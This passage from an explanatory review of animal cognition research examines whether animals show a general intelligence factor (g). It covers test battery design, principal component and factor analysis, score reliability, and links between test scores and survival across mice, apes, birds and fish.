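A battery may be less varied than it looks. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, argue that the tasks usually given to mice are "basically all spatial", despite claims that they make diverse demands. This is too sweeping for the battery Robson describes, since a mouse can learn that a sound predicts a shock without navigating. But tasks can overlap in other ways. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* cites a proposal that associative learning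 (learning that one thing goes with another) may affect test scores more in animals than in humans. An animal that forms associations quickly could then do well on tasks involving sound, smell and colour without being good at other kinds of thinking.

The apparatus can also create overlap between task scores. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, the birds did every task on a touchscreen for food. The researchers acknowledge that a pigeon's scores may be similar across tasks because all the tasks required the same kind of response and the same motivation. They recommend adding spatial reasoning and using different rewards and equipment. They also want a faster battery, since one task took the pigeons about 84 days on average.

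### Weaknesses in battery design

Critics of existing batteries want improvements in task design, the range of abilities tested and the choice of species. The primate battery covers abilities unevenly, with four tasks for space but only one for social learning. When a single task represents a whole ability, any quirk of that task affects the result. For example, monkeys and lemurs may fail the stick task because they cannot grip the stick precisely enough, regardless of what they understand about tools.

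Amici and colleagues reduced this problem by using several tasks for each ability. They analysed data from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks covering inhibition, memory, tracking moved cups and choosing which cloth or string would bring food closer. They excluded tasks that required unusual manual or visual skill. But their battery had no social tasks, and the tasks grouped under one ability may not have belonged together. The grouping fitted the data better when the researchers separated two tasks with transparent barriers from the other inhibition tasks, perhaps because some species find transparent plastic confusing.

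Another weakness of choice tasks is that an animal picking a cup at random still gets food on half or a third of the trials, so it has little reason to concentrate. Fichtel and colleagues cite an experiment in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task with nine options than with two, although the task with nine should have been harder. With nine options, a random guess was right only 11% of the time.

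The most disputed feature of the primate battery is its use of human experimenters, which means that only the children are tested by a member of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no evidence that this significantly affected performance. They also found that the apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, which counts against the idea that fear held the apes back.

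An animal that is bold around humans may still not understand their signals. Pika and colleagues cite research in which young ravens followed other ravens' gaze at about eight weeks of age but did not follow a human's until seven weeks later. Ring-tailed lemurs follow one another's gaze but failed the battery's gaze task. A low score on this task can therefore reflect difficulty with the human demonstrator. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Because people have bred dogs to live with humans, the social tasks may partly measure how well a species is suited to human company.

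*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues more broadly that researchers rarely control how they select subjects from different species, or even use similar procedures. It compares studies of apes and humans with early military intelligence tests, which did not account for differences in how examiners had selected and tested people from different groups. Herrmann and colleagues did better on procedure, since they gave all three species the same tasks. But their samples still differed in upbringing, and each child had a parent in the room, although the parents were told not to help.

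Researchers still use the battery. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, a 2025 study of brain structure, uses scores from 99 chimpanzees on a 13-task version. The researchers standardised each task score before combining the tasks, so that tasks with widely spread scores would not dominate the total. Like IQ scores, the combined scores only show how each individual compares with the others in the group. The 2026 great ape study by Bohn and colleagues used a much shorter battery, which covered a narrower range of skills, and repeated it to separate an ape's lasting strengths from the effects of a good or bad day.

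## Do animals that do well on one task also do well on others?

On average they do, but only slightly. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues analysed 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found a mean of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Differences in one task score therefore typically account for about 3% of the variation in another (0.185 squared is 0.034). Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

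Many individual studies appear far more positive because they report a g factor that explains 30% to 40% of the variation in performance, close to the usual human figure. The two findings are compatible because the percentage doesn't depend only on how strongly the tasks correlate.

### How researchers extract g

Researchers start with a correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of tasks. Most animal studies then use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most between animals. This sum is the first component, and a task's loading is its correlation with that component. If all the tasks load positively, an animal with a high score on the component tends to do well on all of them, and researchers often call the component g.

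The arithmetic is simple when every pair of tasks has the same positive correlation r. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so k tasks have a total variance of k. The first component weights the tasks equally and has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r. Its share of the total is therefore

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

When the correlation between tasks (r) is 0.185, the first component explains about 35% of the variance in five tasks (1.74/5) and about 27% in ten (2.665/10). The tasks are equally related in both cases. The figure is higher for five tasks because the first component of k tasks always explains at least 1/k of the variance, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

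| Number of tasks | Tasks unrelated | Correlation of 0.185 | Correlation of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% | 42% |
| 15 | 7% | 24% | 40% |

Human IQ tests typically combine 11 to 17 measures, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. With 15 measures, the correlations between them must be about 0.36 for the first component to explain 40% of the variance. With five tasks, the correlations need to be only 0.25, and with three, only 0.10. The same percentage can therefore reflect much weaker correlations in an animal study with few tasks than in a human one.

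The share of variance explained also depends on the method. A principal component includes some of the variation peculiar to each task. Factor analysis is meant to separate this from the shared variation, using the model x = λg + e introduced earlier. If every correlation is 0.185, each loading λ is the square root of 0.185, or 0.43, and g explains 18.5% of the variance however many tasks there are. For the same five tasks, one researcher could correctly report 35% using principal component analysis and another 18.5% using factor analysis.

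### Chance and mixed groups

Small samples inflate the share of variance that the first component explains. If two tasks are unrelated, that share would be 50% in an unlimited sample. In a real sample, the correlation r between the tasks is rarely exactly zero, and the share is (1 + |r|)/2, so a chance correlation in either direction raises it. With ten animals and normally distributed scores, the average |r| is about 0.27, which raises the share to 64%. With 100 animals, the average |r| is about 0.08 and the share is 54%.

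Many studies keep any component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it explains more variance than a single task would. This rule doesn't prevent the problem, because the first component almost always meets it. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average 1, so the largest must exceed 1 unless every correlation is exactly zero.

Parallel analysis is a better check. Researchers generate thousands of random data sets with the same number of animals and tasks but no relationship between the tasks. They extract the first component from each and check whether the one from the real data explains more of the variation in scores than, for example, 95% of the random ones. In another version, they shuffle each task's real scores among the animals, which keeps the spread of scores on each task but breaks any connection between tasks.

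Neither version helps if the sample mixes different groups. If a sample has equal numbers of animals from two species, and one species scores two standard deviations higher on every task, the tasks will correlate at 0.5 in the combined sample even if they are unrelated within each species. The first component of five such tasks will explain 60% of the variance.

Differences in age can also strengthen correlations between tasks. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 30 rhesus macaques in which the first component explained 48% of the variance in six measures. The monkeys ranged from young adults to those aged 29 or older, and their scores on the component fell with age. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect ageing, which can harm several abilities at once. If so, it would be weaker among monkeys of the same age.

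*Waiting for a better possibility* (Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton, 2022) reports a much higher figure for Eurasian jays. Ten birds did five tasks covering spatial memory, keeping track of hidden objects and three kinds of learning. The first component explained 93.4% of the variance, which implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.92. All the jays were three years old and came from one social group, so a mixture of species or ages cannot explain the result.

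Chance is a poor explanation too. With ten birds, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.69 to 0.98, and the lower end is still far above the average that Poirier and colleagues found. Something seems to have affected the jays' scores on all five tasks, but it may not have been intelligence. The birds worked for food, and one that cared little about it could have done badly on every task. Correlations this high also require extremely reliable scores, which are hard to get from few trials, and Schnell and colleagues deliberately kept the number of trials low. The result needs repeating in a larger group before it can count as strong evidence for g in jays.

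### Mice, monkeys and apes

Mice provide the strongest evidence, partly because researchers can test more of them. Burkart and colleagues review work in which Galsworthy's team gave 40 mice six tasks, including mazes, a puzzle and a burrowing problem. The first component explained 31% of the variance and was unrelated to anxiety. A later study included 167 siblings, whose scores for g correlated at about 0.2. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so doubling the correlation gives a heritability of about 40%. That is an upper limit, because siblings also share an early environment.

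Matzel's team used five learning tasks similar to those in the rodent battery described earlier. The first component explained 38% of the variance in 56 mice and the same share in a later study of 241. That implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.23. Chance can inflate the correlations very little in a sample of 241, so they are probably real, though modest. A subset of the mice also took extra spatial tasks, and their scores showed a spatial factor in addition to the general one.

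Other mouse studies found weaker evidence for a general factor. Locurto's team tested 60 mice on mazes, barriers and working memory, and the first component explained just 19.4% of the variance. In a later pair of experiments, the team found a general factor only after removing the control measures from the analysis. There was good reason to remove them, since activity in an open space is not a cognitive ability.

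The best-known monkey study, *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009), used a broader battery. It tested 22 cotton-top tamarins on 11 tasks, including reversal learning, tracking objects and getting food out of a puzzle. All the tasks loaded positively on a general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.54. The factor explained about 13% of the variance in a typical task, based on the average of the squared loadings.

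The positive loadings are weaker evidence than they look, because the statistical model defines a loading as the square root of one variance divided by the sum of two variances, which cannot be negative. In a more informative check, the monkeys' estimated general ability correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task 64.5% of the time, excluding ties. Only 2.4% of 10,000 simulations with random scores did better. This is reasonable evidence for a weak common factor in one small colony. Banerjee and colleagues add that some of their tasks had low reliability, which may have hidden stronger relationships.

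In chimpanzees, different analyses of similar tasks have led to opposite conclusions. In 2010, Herrmann's team reanalysed chimpanzees' and children's scores on 15 of the 16 tasks in the Primate Cognition Test Battery. They found two factors in the chimpanzees' scores, one for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social tasks. The children's scores had separate spatial, physical and social factors. Neither group showed a general factor, g. Since many other studies have found g in humans, its absence in the children suggests that this battery, or this way of analysing it, may be poor at detecting g in chimpanzees too.

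In 2014, Hopkins's team did report g in 99 chimpanzees that had taken 13 of the battery's tasks. Parallel analysis supported the finding, and the results were stable when the team retested 86 of the animals two years later. The researchers estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in g. However, this does not show that the factor is intelligence, because chimpanzees could also inherit a tendency to be calm or attentive during tests.

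Part of the disagreement comes from a procedure called rotation. After extracting several components, researchers can redistribute the variance among them so that each task loads strongly on one component and weakly on the rest. This makes separate abilities easier to see but tends to hide a general factor (g). A rotated analysis of Hopkins's data appeared to show no g, while an unrotated analysis of the same correlations did show one. Burkart and colleagues recommend unrotated solutions when looking for g. Task loadings on the unrotated component still ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was almost unrelated to it.

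### Dogs, birds, lemurs and fish

Arden and Adams tested 68 border collies in 2016 and found a general factor that explained 17% of the variation. This figure comes from a factor model, so it can't be compared directly with the 38% in mice. If the correlations were equal, five tasks with the same underlying relationship would give a first component of about 34%. The greater concern is that the tasks had little variety. Four of the six required the dogs to find a way around a barrier, and the other two tested whether they could follow a human's pointing and whether they could choose the larger amount.

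Researchers gave 22 pigeons touchscreen tests of associative learning, reversal learning, memory and reaction time, although not every bird completed all four. The results depended on whether the analysis included reaction time. When it did, it produced two components, and neither had positive loadings for every task. When reaction time was left out, the remaining tasks all loaded positively on the first component. The researchers had reason to run the analysis both ways, because they could not separate a pigeon's decision time from its movement time. But the birds were between 1 and 18 years old, and age affected the results, so the positive loadings are weak evidence for g.

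In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) tested wild Australian magpies on associative learning, spatial memory, judging quantities and remembering where a person had hidden food, the last of which they counted as a social task. Five of the six correlations between tasks were positive, but none was statistically significant. Among the 36 birds that completed all four tasks, the first component explained 41% of the variance. The average loading on this component was 0.61, just above the range that contained 95% of the results when the researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times (0.01 to 0.58).

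The social task loaded weakly on the first component and strongly on a second, which Blackburn and colleagues took as tentative support for separate physical and social domains. But the second component had an eigenvalue of 1.017, so it explained almost exactly as much variance as a single task. This component may reflect only that the social task had little in common with the others. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one social task, they cannot tell whether it stood apart because it was social. In an earlier study of magpies that used four physical tasks, the first component explained 64.6% of the variance.

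Some studies find no general factor. *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel, 2021) reports 1,104 tests on two species of wild mouse lemur. Grey mouse lemurs, which eat a varied diet, were better at extracting food and learning a maze. The more specialised Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs were faster at learning which shape or position marked food. The researchers found no general factor within either species.

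This result is less decisive than it may seem from the number of tests. The researchers caught 154 lemurs, but only 21 grey mouse lemurs and nine Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs completed enough tasks for the fuller analysis within each species. A second analysis included 76 grey and 19 Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs but left out the discrimination and reversal tasks. Some scores were also inconsistent when the researchers repeated a test, including errors on the cylinder task and the time taken to pull a string for food.

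Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, designed their study to give g a good chance of appearing. They caught 80 female cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, at two sites with different social conditions. The final analysis covered 69 of the fish on three tasks: learning a reversed rule, swimming around a barrier without bumping into it, and choosing the plate with more squares. The correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.03, −0.14 and −0.05. The first component explained 38.5% of the variance, almost the same as in Matzel's mice, but with only three tasks the minimum possible was 33%. The number task also loaded negatively on it.

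The fish also took a second test of self-control. They had to eat less-preferred flakes before prawn, because the experimenter removed the plate once they ate any prawn. Fish that did well on this test tended to do worse at the barrier (a correlation of −0.28), which Aellen and colleagues could not explain. They argue that the overall result is evidence against the idea that any brain will automatically produce g, but call the study preliminary. With 69 fish, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.24, so weak positive relationships remain possible. Other fish may show positive relationships, since the *'animal cognition' directory* lists a 2022 paper by Prentice and colleagues whose title reports positive correlation in guppies.

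Working backwards from the first component gives a rough average correlation for each study:

| Animals | Measures | First component | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| 40 mice | 6 | 31% | 0.17 |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| 36 magpies | 4 | 41% | 0.22 |
| 69 cleaner fish | 3 | 38.5% | 0.08 |
| 10 Eurasian jays | 5 | 93% | 0.92 |

These estimates assume that all the correlations in a study are equal, and chance pushes them up. The fish correlations really averaged −0.05.

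Most of these samples are too small to answer the question. Researchers need about 230 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.185 at the usual significance level. Of the studies in the table, only the largest mouse study has that many. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that in three earlier searches for a general factor, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25. Such studies typically had fewer than 20 animals. A small study is therefore weak evidence about whether g exists, whether it finds no significant correlations or a large first component.

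The true average correlation could also be higher than 0.185, because measurement error lowers correlations. If the tasks typically had a reliability of 0.5, the true average would be 0.37, about the same as in the human example above. We would need to know how reliable the tasks were to make this correction with confidence.

### What does the common factor measure?

Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence from rodents and primates fits general intelligence (g) better than a collection of entirely separate abilities. Their best support comes from experiments on mice. In one study of 43 mice, Matzel's team compared g with 21 other measures, such as running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Differences in physical ability or fear did not explain g, but mice with high g explored more.

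Further experiments made it less likely that some mice did better across tasks because they explored more, which would give them more opportunities to find the food. Anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more but did not improve their learning. Repeatedly putting young mice in new environments also increased exploration later without raising g. Training that made demands on working memory did raise g, mainly by improving attention.

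Mice with high g also did better on harder problems outside the standard battery. They were better at finding efficient ways to search a complex maze and at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out familiar ones. This is stronger evidence of general intelligence than the size of a first component, because a factor that reflected only simple learning might not have predicted reasoning.

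Burkart and colleagues turned this approach into a list of criteria for deciding whether a statistical factor reflects general intelligence. By 2017, researchers had applied far more of them to rodents than to primates:

| Question | Applied to g in rodents? | Applied to g in primates? |
|---|---|---|
| Can motivation, anxiety or physical ability explain the results? | Yes | No |
| Does g correlate with working memory, attention and self-control? | Yes | No |
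| Does training these control abilities raise g? | Yes | No |
| Does g correlate with brain size? | Yes | No |
| Does g predict performance on very difficult tasks? | Yes | No |
| Does g predict the ability to transfer solutions between domains? | No | No |
| Does g predict success in real life? | No | No |

The brain-size criterion may be less useful than the others. In a commentary on the article, Matzel and Sauce note that brain size explains only about 8% of the variation in intelligence among people. They also suggest that higher intelligence could lead to larger brains rather than the reverse, because more intelligent individuals may seek out more experience, which promotes brain growth.

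In primates, motivation remains a serious alternative to general intelligence as an explanation for why some individuals do well across tasks. Burkart and colleagues describe research on marmosets and their relatives in which females did better than males on problem-solving tasks. Females are usually more interested in food, while males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for attention, the males did just as well. If such differences affect every task in a battery, they will make some individuals look more intelligent than others. Blackburn and colleagues checked for this in their magpies and found that body mass, foraging and the time taken to approach a task did not predict performance.

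Many animal tasks may depend on associative learning, and *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, warns that this could produce something like g. Learning associations quickly would be useful in many situations, so it is domain-general to some extent, but it is a more limited ability than reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. The mouse experiments on harder problems partly answer this objection, but most bird studies include nothing comparable.

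The choice of tasks can also hide g. Burkart and colleagues argue that animals with the same general ability may become specialists through experience. One chimpanzee might practise using tools until the skill becomes automatic, while another becomes skilled at something else. Their scores on different tasks would then be unrelated, even if both had used general intelligence to learn. Laboratory mice grow up in nearly identical conditions, which may be why g is easier to find in them. The argument is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any negative result. To avoid this, they would need to choose animals with similar upbringings and exclude heavily practised skills before seeing the scores.

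Even a perfectly measured positive correlation would not prove that animals have one general ability. Aellen and colleagues cite a 1916 argument by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. Suppose a brain has many small, independent processes, and each task uses a random selection of them. If every process matters equally and each task uses 18.5% of them, two tasks will overlap enough to correlate at 0.185 on average. The correlations would look like g, even though no single process affected every task. In another theory, abilities start out separate and become correlated because they help one another develop.

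In another commentary, Martins and Di Paolo object to treating general intelligence and separate modules as the only two options. They give the example of a bundle of nerve fibres that links hearing with cognitive control and is unusually well developed in humans. It improves memory for words and the ability to process sequences, which helps with language, music and complex actions, but not necessarily with spatial or social tasks. If animal brains have similar features, abilities could cluster in ways that neither g nor a list of single-purpose skills describes well.

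A further commentary argues that the most important evidence, that animal g predicts success outside the test as human g does, is still missing. Showing that mouse g predicts working memory or reasoning is useful, but both are still measured with cognitive tests in a laboratory. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* similarly describes the common factor found in dogs as only a statistical construct until further evidence supports it.

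The few studies linking animal g to outcomes outside the test have conflicting results. In one study of 21 male bowerbirds, those with higher scores on a weak general factor had more mating success. Another study, of 11 bowerbirds, found a stronger factor but no link with mating success. In the wild-bird study with the warning about associative learning, birds with higher general cognitive performance were less successful at raising chicks.

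Burkart and colleagues had anticipated that g might not predict reproduction, because investing in intelligence could leave an animal with less time or energy for things like watching for predators. They suggest looking at whether animals with high g are better at finding food when it is scarce, rising in social rank or acquiring a wide range of learned behaviours. These would be fair tests only if researchers said in advance which outcome g should predict in the species they are studying. Otherwise they could count a success as evidence for general intelligence and explain away a failure as a trade-off.

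## Does a task measure the ability it is named after?

When animals do each task only once, researchers cannot tell whether weak correlations between tasks come from separate abilities or from measurement error. They first need to check whether an animal gets similar scores when it repeats a task. They can then test whether different tasks meant to measure the same ability rank the animals in the same order, and whether the scores predict anything outside the test.

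### How consistent are the scores?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*. Bohn's team ran 28 rounds of tests, usually two weeks apart, on 43 great apes at Leipzig Zoo (24 chimpanzees, eight bonobos, six gorillas and five orangutans), although some apes missed rounds.

| Task | Correct response | Trials per round | Group performance over time |
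|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze following | Look up when the experimenter looks at the ceiling | 8 | Fell early on, then stayed low |
| Direct causal inference | Choose the shaken cup when it rattles | 12 | Above chance throughout |
| Inference by exclusion | Choose the other cup when the shaken one is silent | 12 | Mostly at chance in the first 14 rounds, then rose |
| Quantity discrimination | Choose seven pieces of food over five | 12 | Above chance throughout |
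| Delay of gratification (last 14 rounds only) | Wait 20 seconds for two pellets instead of taking one immediately | 12 | Varied, with no clear trend |

The researchers used latent state-trait models, which divide a score into three parts:

Y = T + ζ + ε

Y is an ape's performance on half of a task's trials in one round. T is the lasting difference between that ape and the others, ζ (zeta) is a temporary influence, such as being distracted that day, and ε is measurement error. The two halves of a round share T and ζ, so any difference between their scores comes from error. Different rounds share only T, so any extra difference between rounds comes from temporary influences.

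The reliability of Y, the share of its variation that comes from T and ζ, was about 0.75 for most tasks but only 0.47 for quantity discrimination. Lasting differences between apes made up more than 75% of the reliable variation, so for a typical task they accounted for at least 56% of all the variation in half-test scores (0.75 × 0.75), while error accounted for 25%. The complete tests were more reliable because they had twice as many trials. If the two halves were equally reliable, the reliability of the complete test is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the reliability of each half. This gives about 0.86 for most tasks and 0.64 for quantity discrimination.

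In every round of the quantity task, the apes chose the larger amount more often than chance, which is good evidence that apes can tell seven from five. The results for individuals were poor, so the task is much weaker evidence about which ape is best at it. Völter and colleagues warn that this problem may be common among tasks that produce the same result in nearly every animal.

In the inference by exclusion task, scores separated individuals fairly well, but the group result depended on when the researchers tested. In the first months, a single round of testing would usually have suggested that the apes could not make the inference. Halfway through the second phase, a few apes, mostly from one of the two chimpanzee groups, suddenly improved and stayed better.

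A sixth task, which required the apes to switch between rules, produced neither stable nor reliable scores, and the researchers dropped it after the first phase. If they had given it only once, as part of a battery, its scores would probably not have correlated with those of any other task.

Even moderately unreliable scores can make a real relationship much harder to detect. If the true correlation between two abilities is 0.5 and the tasks have reliabilities of 0.47 and 0.75, the observed correlation will be about 0.30 (0.5 × √(0.47 × 0.75) = 0.297). Researchers need about 29 animals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but 84, almost three times as many, for a correlation of 0.3.

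Scores in most other species appear less consistent. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species, including insects, snails, birds and people. Repeatability is the share of variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between individuals. When animals repeated the same task, average repeatability was between 0.15 and 0.28, depending on whether the analysis adjusted for test order, age and sex. When they took different tasks meant to measure the same ability, it was between 0.20 and 0.27. The average for animal personality traits, such as boldness, is 0.37.

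These figures are not directly comparable with the apes' 0.75, because real changes between occasions lower repeatability. Even so, lasting differences explained at least 56% of the variation in most of the apes' half-test scores, about twice the highest average for repeated tasks in the meta-analysis. The Leipzig apes were used to being tested, had the same experimenter throughout and completed up to 12 trials of each task per round, whereas many of the animals in the meta-analysis did each task only twice.

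The average repeatabilities in the meta-analysis by Cauchoix and colleagues are too uncertain to correct for measurement error in the average correlation of 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found between animal tasks. If every task had a reliability of 0.28, the true correlation would be about 0.66 (0.185/0.28). With a reliability of 0.15, it would be 1.23, which is above the maximum of 1 for a correlation. Figures for the specific tasks in a battery would be better, but Cauchoix and colleagues found only six publications that reported repeatability and had to calculate the rest from data that researchers supplied.

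Consistency also depends on the circumstances and the interval between tests. *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance* retested magpies over three years and found significant repeatability for associative learning, reversal learning and a general score. Repeatability was not quite significant for spatial memory and inhibitory control. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies*, scores were repeatable overall but not between the breeding and non-breeding seasons. *Stressfulness of the design influences consistency of cognitive measures* found no consistency in wild mice between more and less stressful versions of a maze test. The same battery may therefore rank animals differently depending on the season or level of stress.

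*The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, 2024) found that general intelligence was the most stable cognitive ability over time in humans, although many specific abilities were similarly stable. But stable scores alone do not show which ability a task measures. The Leipzig researchers acknowledge that lasting differences in attention or motivation could explain why the apes' scores on several tasks were related.

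### Several tasks for one ability

Researchers can try to separate an ability from other influences on the scores by using a multi-trait multi-method battery. This tests several abilities (the traits) with several tasks for each (the methods). If the tasks measure the abilities they are named after, the strongest correlations should be between tasks for the same ability.

Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, built such a battery for three executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal:

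| Ability | What the three tasks had in common |
|---|---|
| Inhibition | Choose an opaque container instead of a transparent one with visible food that is out of reach |
| Working memory | Remember where a reward is while searching for another |
| Attention shifting | Stop relying on a feature that used to indicate the reward and use a different one |

The nine tasks form 36 pairs, of which nine test the same ability and 27 test different abilities. The researchers made the three tasks for each ability look as different as possible. For inhibition, one task used two boxes, another used 24 cylinders and the third used a grid of small doors.

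The researchers also checked whether the animals made the kinds of mistakes expected if each task measured its intended ability. On one memory task, chimpanzees were right 60% of the time when they had only one reward to find, but 38% when a second search interfered, as expected if the task depends on working memory. On another, they were right 63% of the time without a second search and 65% with one, so there was little sign that the second search interfered.

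The data came from 185 children and 55 chimpanzees. In both species, correlations between tasks were low to moderate and did not cluster among tasks meant to measure the same ability. Inhibition, working memory and shifting were each measured with three tasks, and a single factor for each ability explained the scores no better than a model that treated every task as separate. After leaving out tasks that did not suit the analysis, the researchers found some evidence of a broader common factor, but it explained only 16% of the variance among the children and 19% among the chimpanzees.

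Chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda did better than those at the Sweetwaters sanctuary in Kenya on two inhibition tasks but worse on the third. This is another reason for doubt, because a researcher who used only one of these tasks could have concluded that either population had better self-control, depending on which task it was.

Völter and colleagues consider several explanations. Inhibition, working memory and shifting may not be separate abilities in young children and chimpanzees, or performance may have depended too much on features specific to each task. Some of the tasks had only moderate reliability, which would have limited the correlations. The samples were also small for this kind of analysis, and only 95 of the children completed all nine tasks. Studies of human adults find separate shifting and memory factors, but they often use very similar computerised or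 written tasks, so some of the correlation may come from the shared format.

An earlier reanalysis raises the same problem for the two best-known tests of inhibitory control in animals. Species that do well on the cylinder task also tend to do well on the A-not-B task, in which an animal must stop searching a cup that used to hold food. Völter and colleagues (2018) did not find this pattern among individuals when they analyzed data on 192 animals from 15 species. Animals that passed the A-not-B task tended to do slightly worse on the cylinder task, although this difference was not significant. The A-not-B task consisted of one trial, so its low reliability could have hidden a real relationship.

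More direct evidence also suggests that the A-not-B task may be mislabeled as a test of inhibitory control. New Caledonian crows improved substantially on it after training to track the movements of a hand, but not after experience with reversal learning, another supposed test of inhibitory control. For crows, at least, the task may depend more on following the experimenter's hand than on resisting an old habit.

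Tests of self-control also agree poorly with each other in humans. Völter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 33,000 people in which executive function tasks had an average correlation of 0.15 with each other. Researchers who study humans can compare such tasks with questionnaires and reports from people who know the participant, and these agreed with each other better than the tasks did.

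### When only the colours change

If tasks as different as boxes and grids give different results, perhaps the researchers changed too much at once. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) tested a much smaller change with pheasants. They raised 200 chicks under the same conditions and offered them nine tasks. In one task, the chicks learned that a green ring marked a well with a mealworm and a blue ring marked a blocked one. The researchers then reversed the colours. Later, the chicks did both the original task and the reversal with yellow and pink.

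Thirty-one birds completed all the tasks. Their speed at learning the first pair of colours had a correlation of −0.07 with their speed at learning the second. For the two reversals, which were nearly identical tasks, the correlation was 0.13. Performance on the first reversal correlated more strongly (0.41) with catching a mealworm that jerked about on the hand of a modified clock.

With only 31 birds, the true correlation between the two reversals could plausibly be 0.4. A larger analysis, *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, included 111 birds that completed all four colour tasks. The correlation was 0.06 between the two learning tasks and 0.16 between the two reversals. These birds came from the same flock, so the result is not independent confirmation, but it makes a strong relationship much less likely.

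The colours may have mattered. On their first choice between green and blue, 105 of 166 birds pecked at blue, the wrong answer. With yellow and pink, 105 of 179 chose yellow, the right answer. The researchers doubt that these preferences affected their measure of learning speed, because it accounted for how much each bird improved. But every bird had the same colours in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effects of colour, practice and age.

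A single factor explained 36% of the variance in the four colour tasks, about as much as in many studies that report g. The researchers called it "a", for associative learning, because all the tasks involved learning which colour led to food. The six correlations between the tasks averaged only 0.13, so even that name overstates what they shared.

The nine-task pheasant battery shows how easily the choice of tasks can create a general factor. Van Horik and colleagues found no significant factor when they analysed all nine tasks together. They then tried all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 sets produced a significant factor, which explained about 29% to 36% of the variance. A team that happened to choose one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants. The first reversal task usually loaded positively on the factor and reaching around a transparent barrier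 usually loaded negatively, although researchers use both tasks to measure inhibitory control.

### Do the scores predict survival or breeding?

A test score is more credible if it predicts something in an animal's life that should depend on the ability. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert and recorded which survived the dry season. Mice that did better at escaping from a box or reaching around a barrier lived longer, as did males that were better at reversal learning.

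But mice that did better on another problem, opening lids to get food, died sooner. Rochais and colleagues had classified both lid-opening and the escape box as problem-solving, yet scores on the two tasks were unrelated and had opposite relationships with survival. The researchers suggest that bold or hungry mice may have opened more lids and also taken more risks in the wild. If so, the lid task measured boldness or hunger rather than problem-solving ability.

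The positive results are also fragile. Only 13 of 135 mice failed to open the door of the escape box at the first attempt, so the link with survival depends on a few poor performers. The survival analysis for the barrier task included 31 mice. All four significant results had p-values between 0.033 and 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also combined the scores from all the tasks into a possible measure of g, but this composite did not predict survival.

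*How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of this kind. Fitness means success in surviving and reproducing, which researchers usually estimate from a partial measure such as the number of chicks in one season. Of 211 relationships between cognitive scores and fitness, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. In the other 62, better performance went with higher fitness in 48 cases and lower fitness in 14.

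If there were no real links and researchers had reported every test, about 11 of the 211 results would have been significant by chance, roughly half of them positive. Instead, 48 were significant and positive. But studies with larger samples were less likely to find a significant relationship, which suggests that small studies with nonsignificant results often go unpublished. About 69% of the significant results came with restrictions, such as applying to only one sex. None of the studies was preregistered, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers had predicted those restrictions or found them by searching the data.

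Madden and colleagues also found that task scores were linked to survival more often than to reproduction, and that broad measures such as problem-solving were linked to fitness more often than measures of specific abilities. More abilities can affect the score on a broad task, which could explain why it predicts fitness more often.

A test can be valid even if its scores don't predict fitness. A good memory test might fail to predict survival in a year when food is plentiful. Comparing scores with behaviour that depends more directly on the ability would be a fairer check. For a test of spatial memory, researchers could record how often the same animals find their own food stores in the wild.

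### Small samples and exaggerated results

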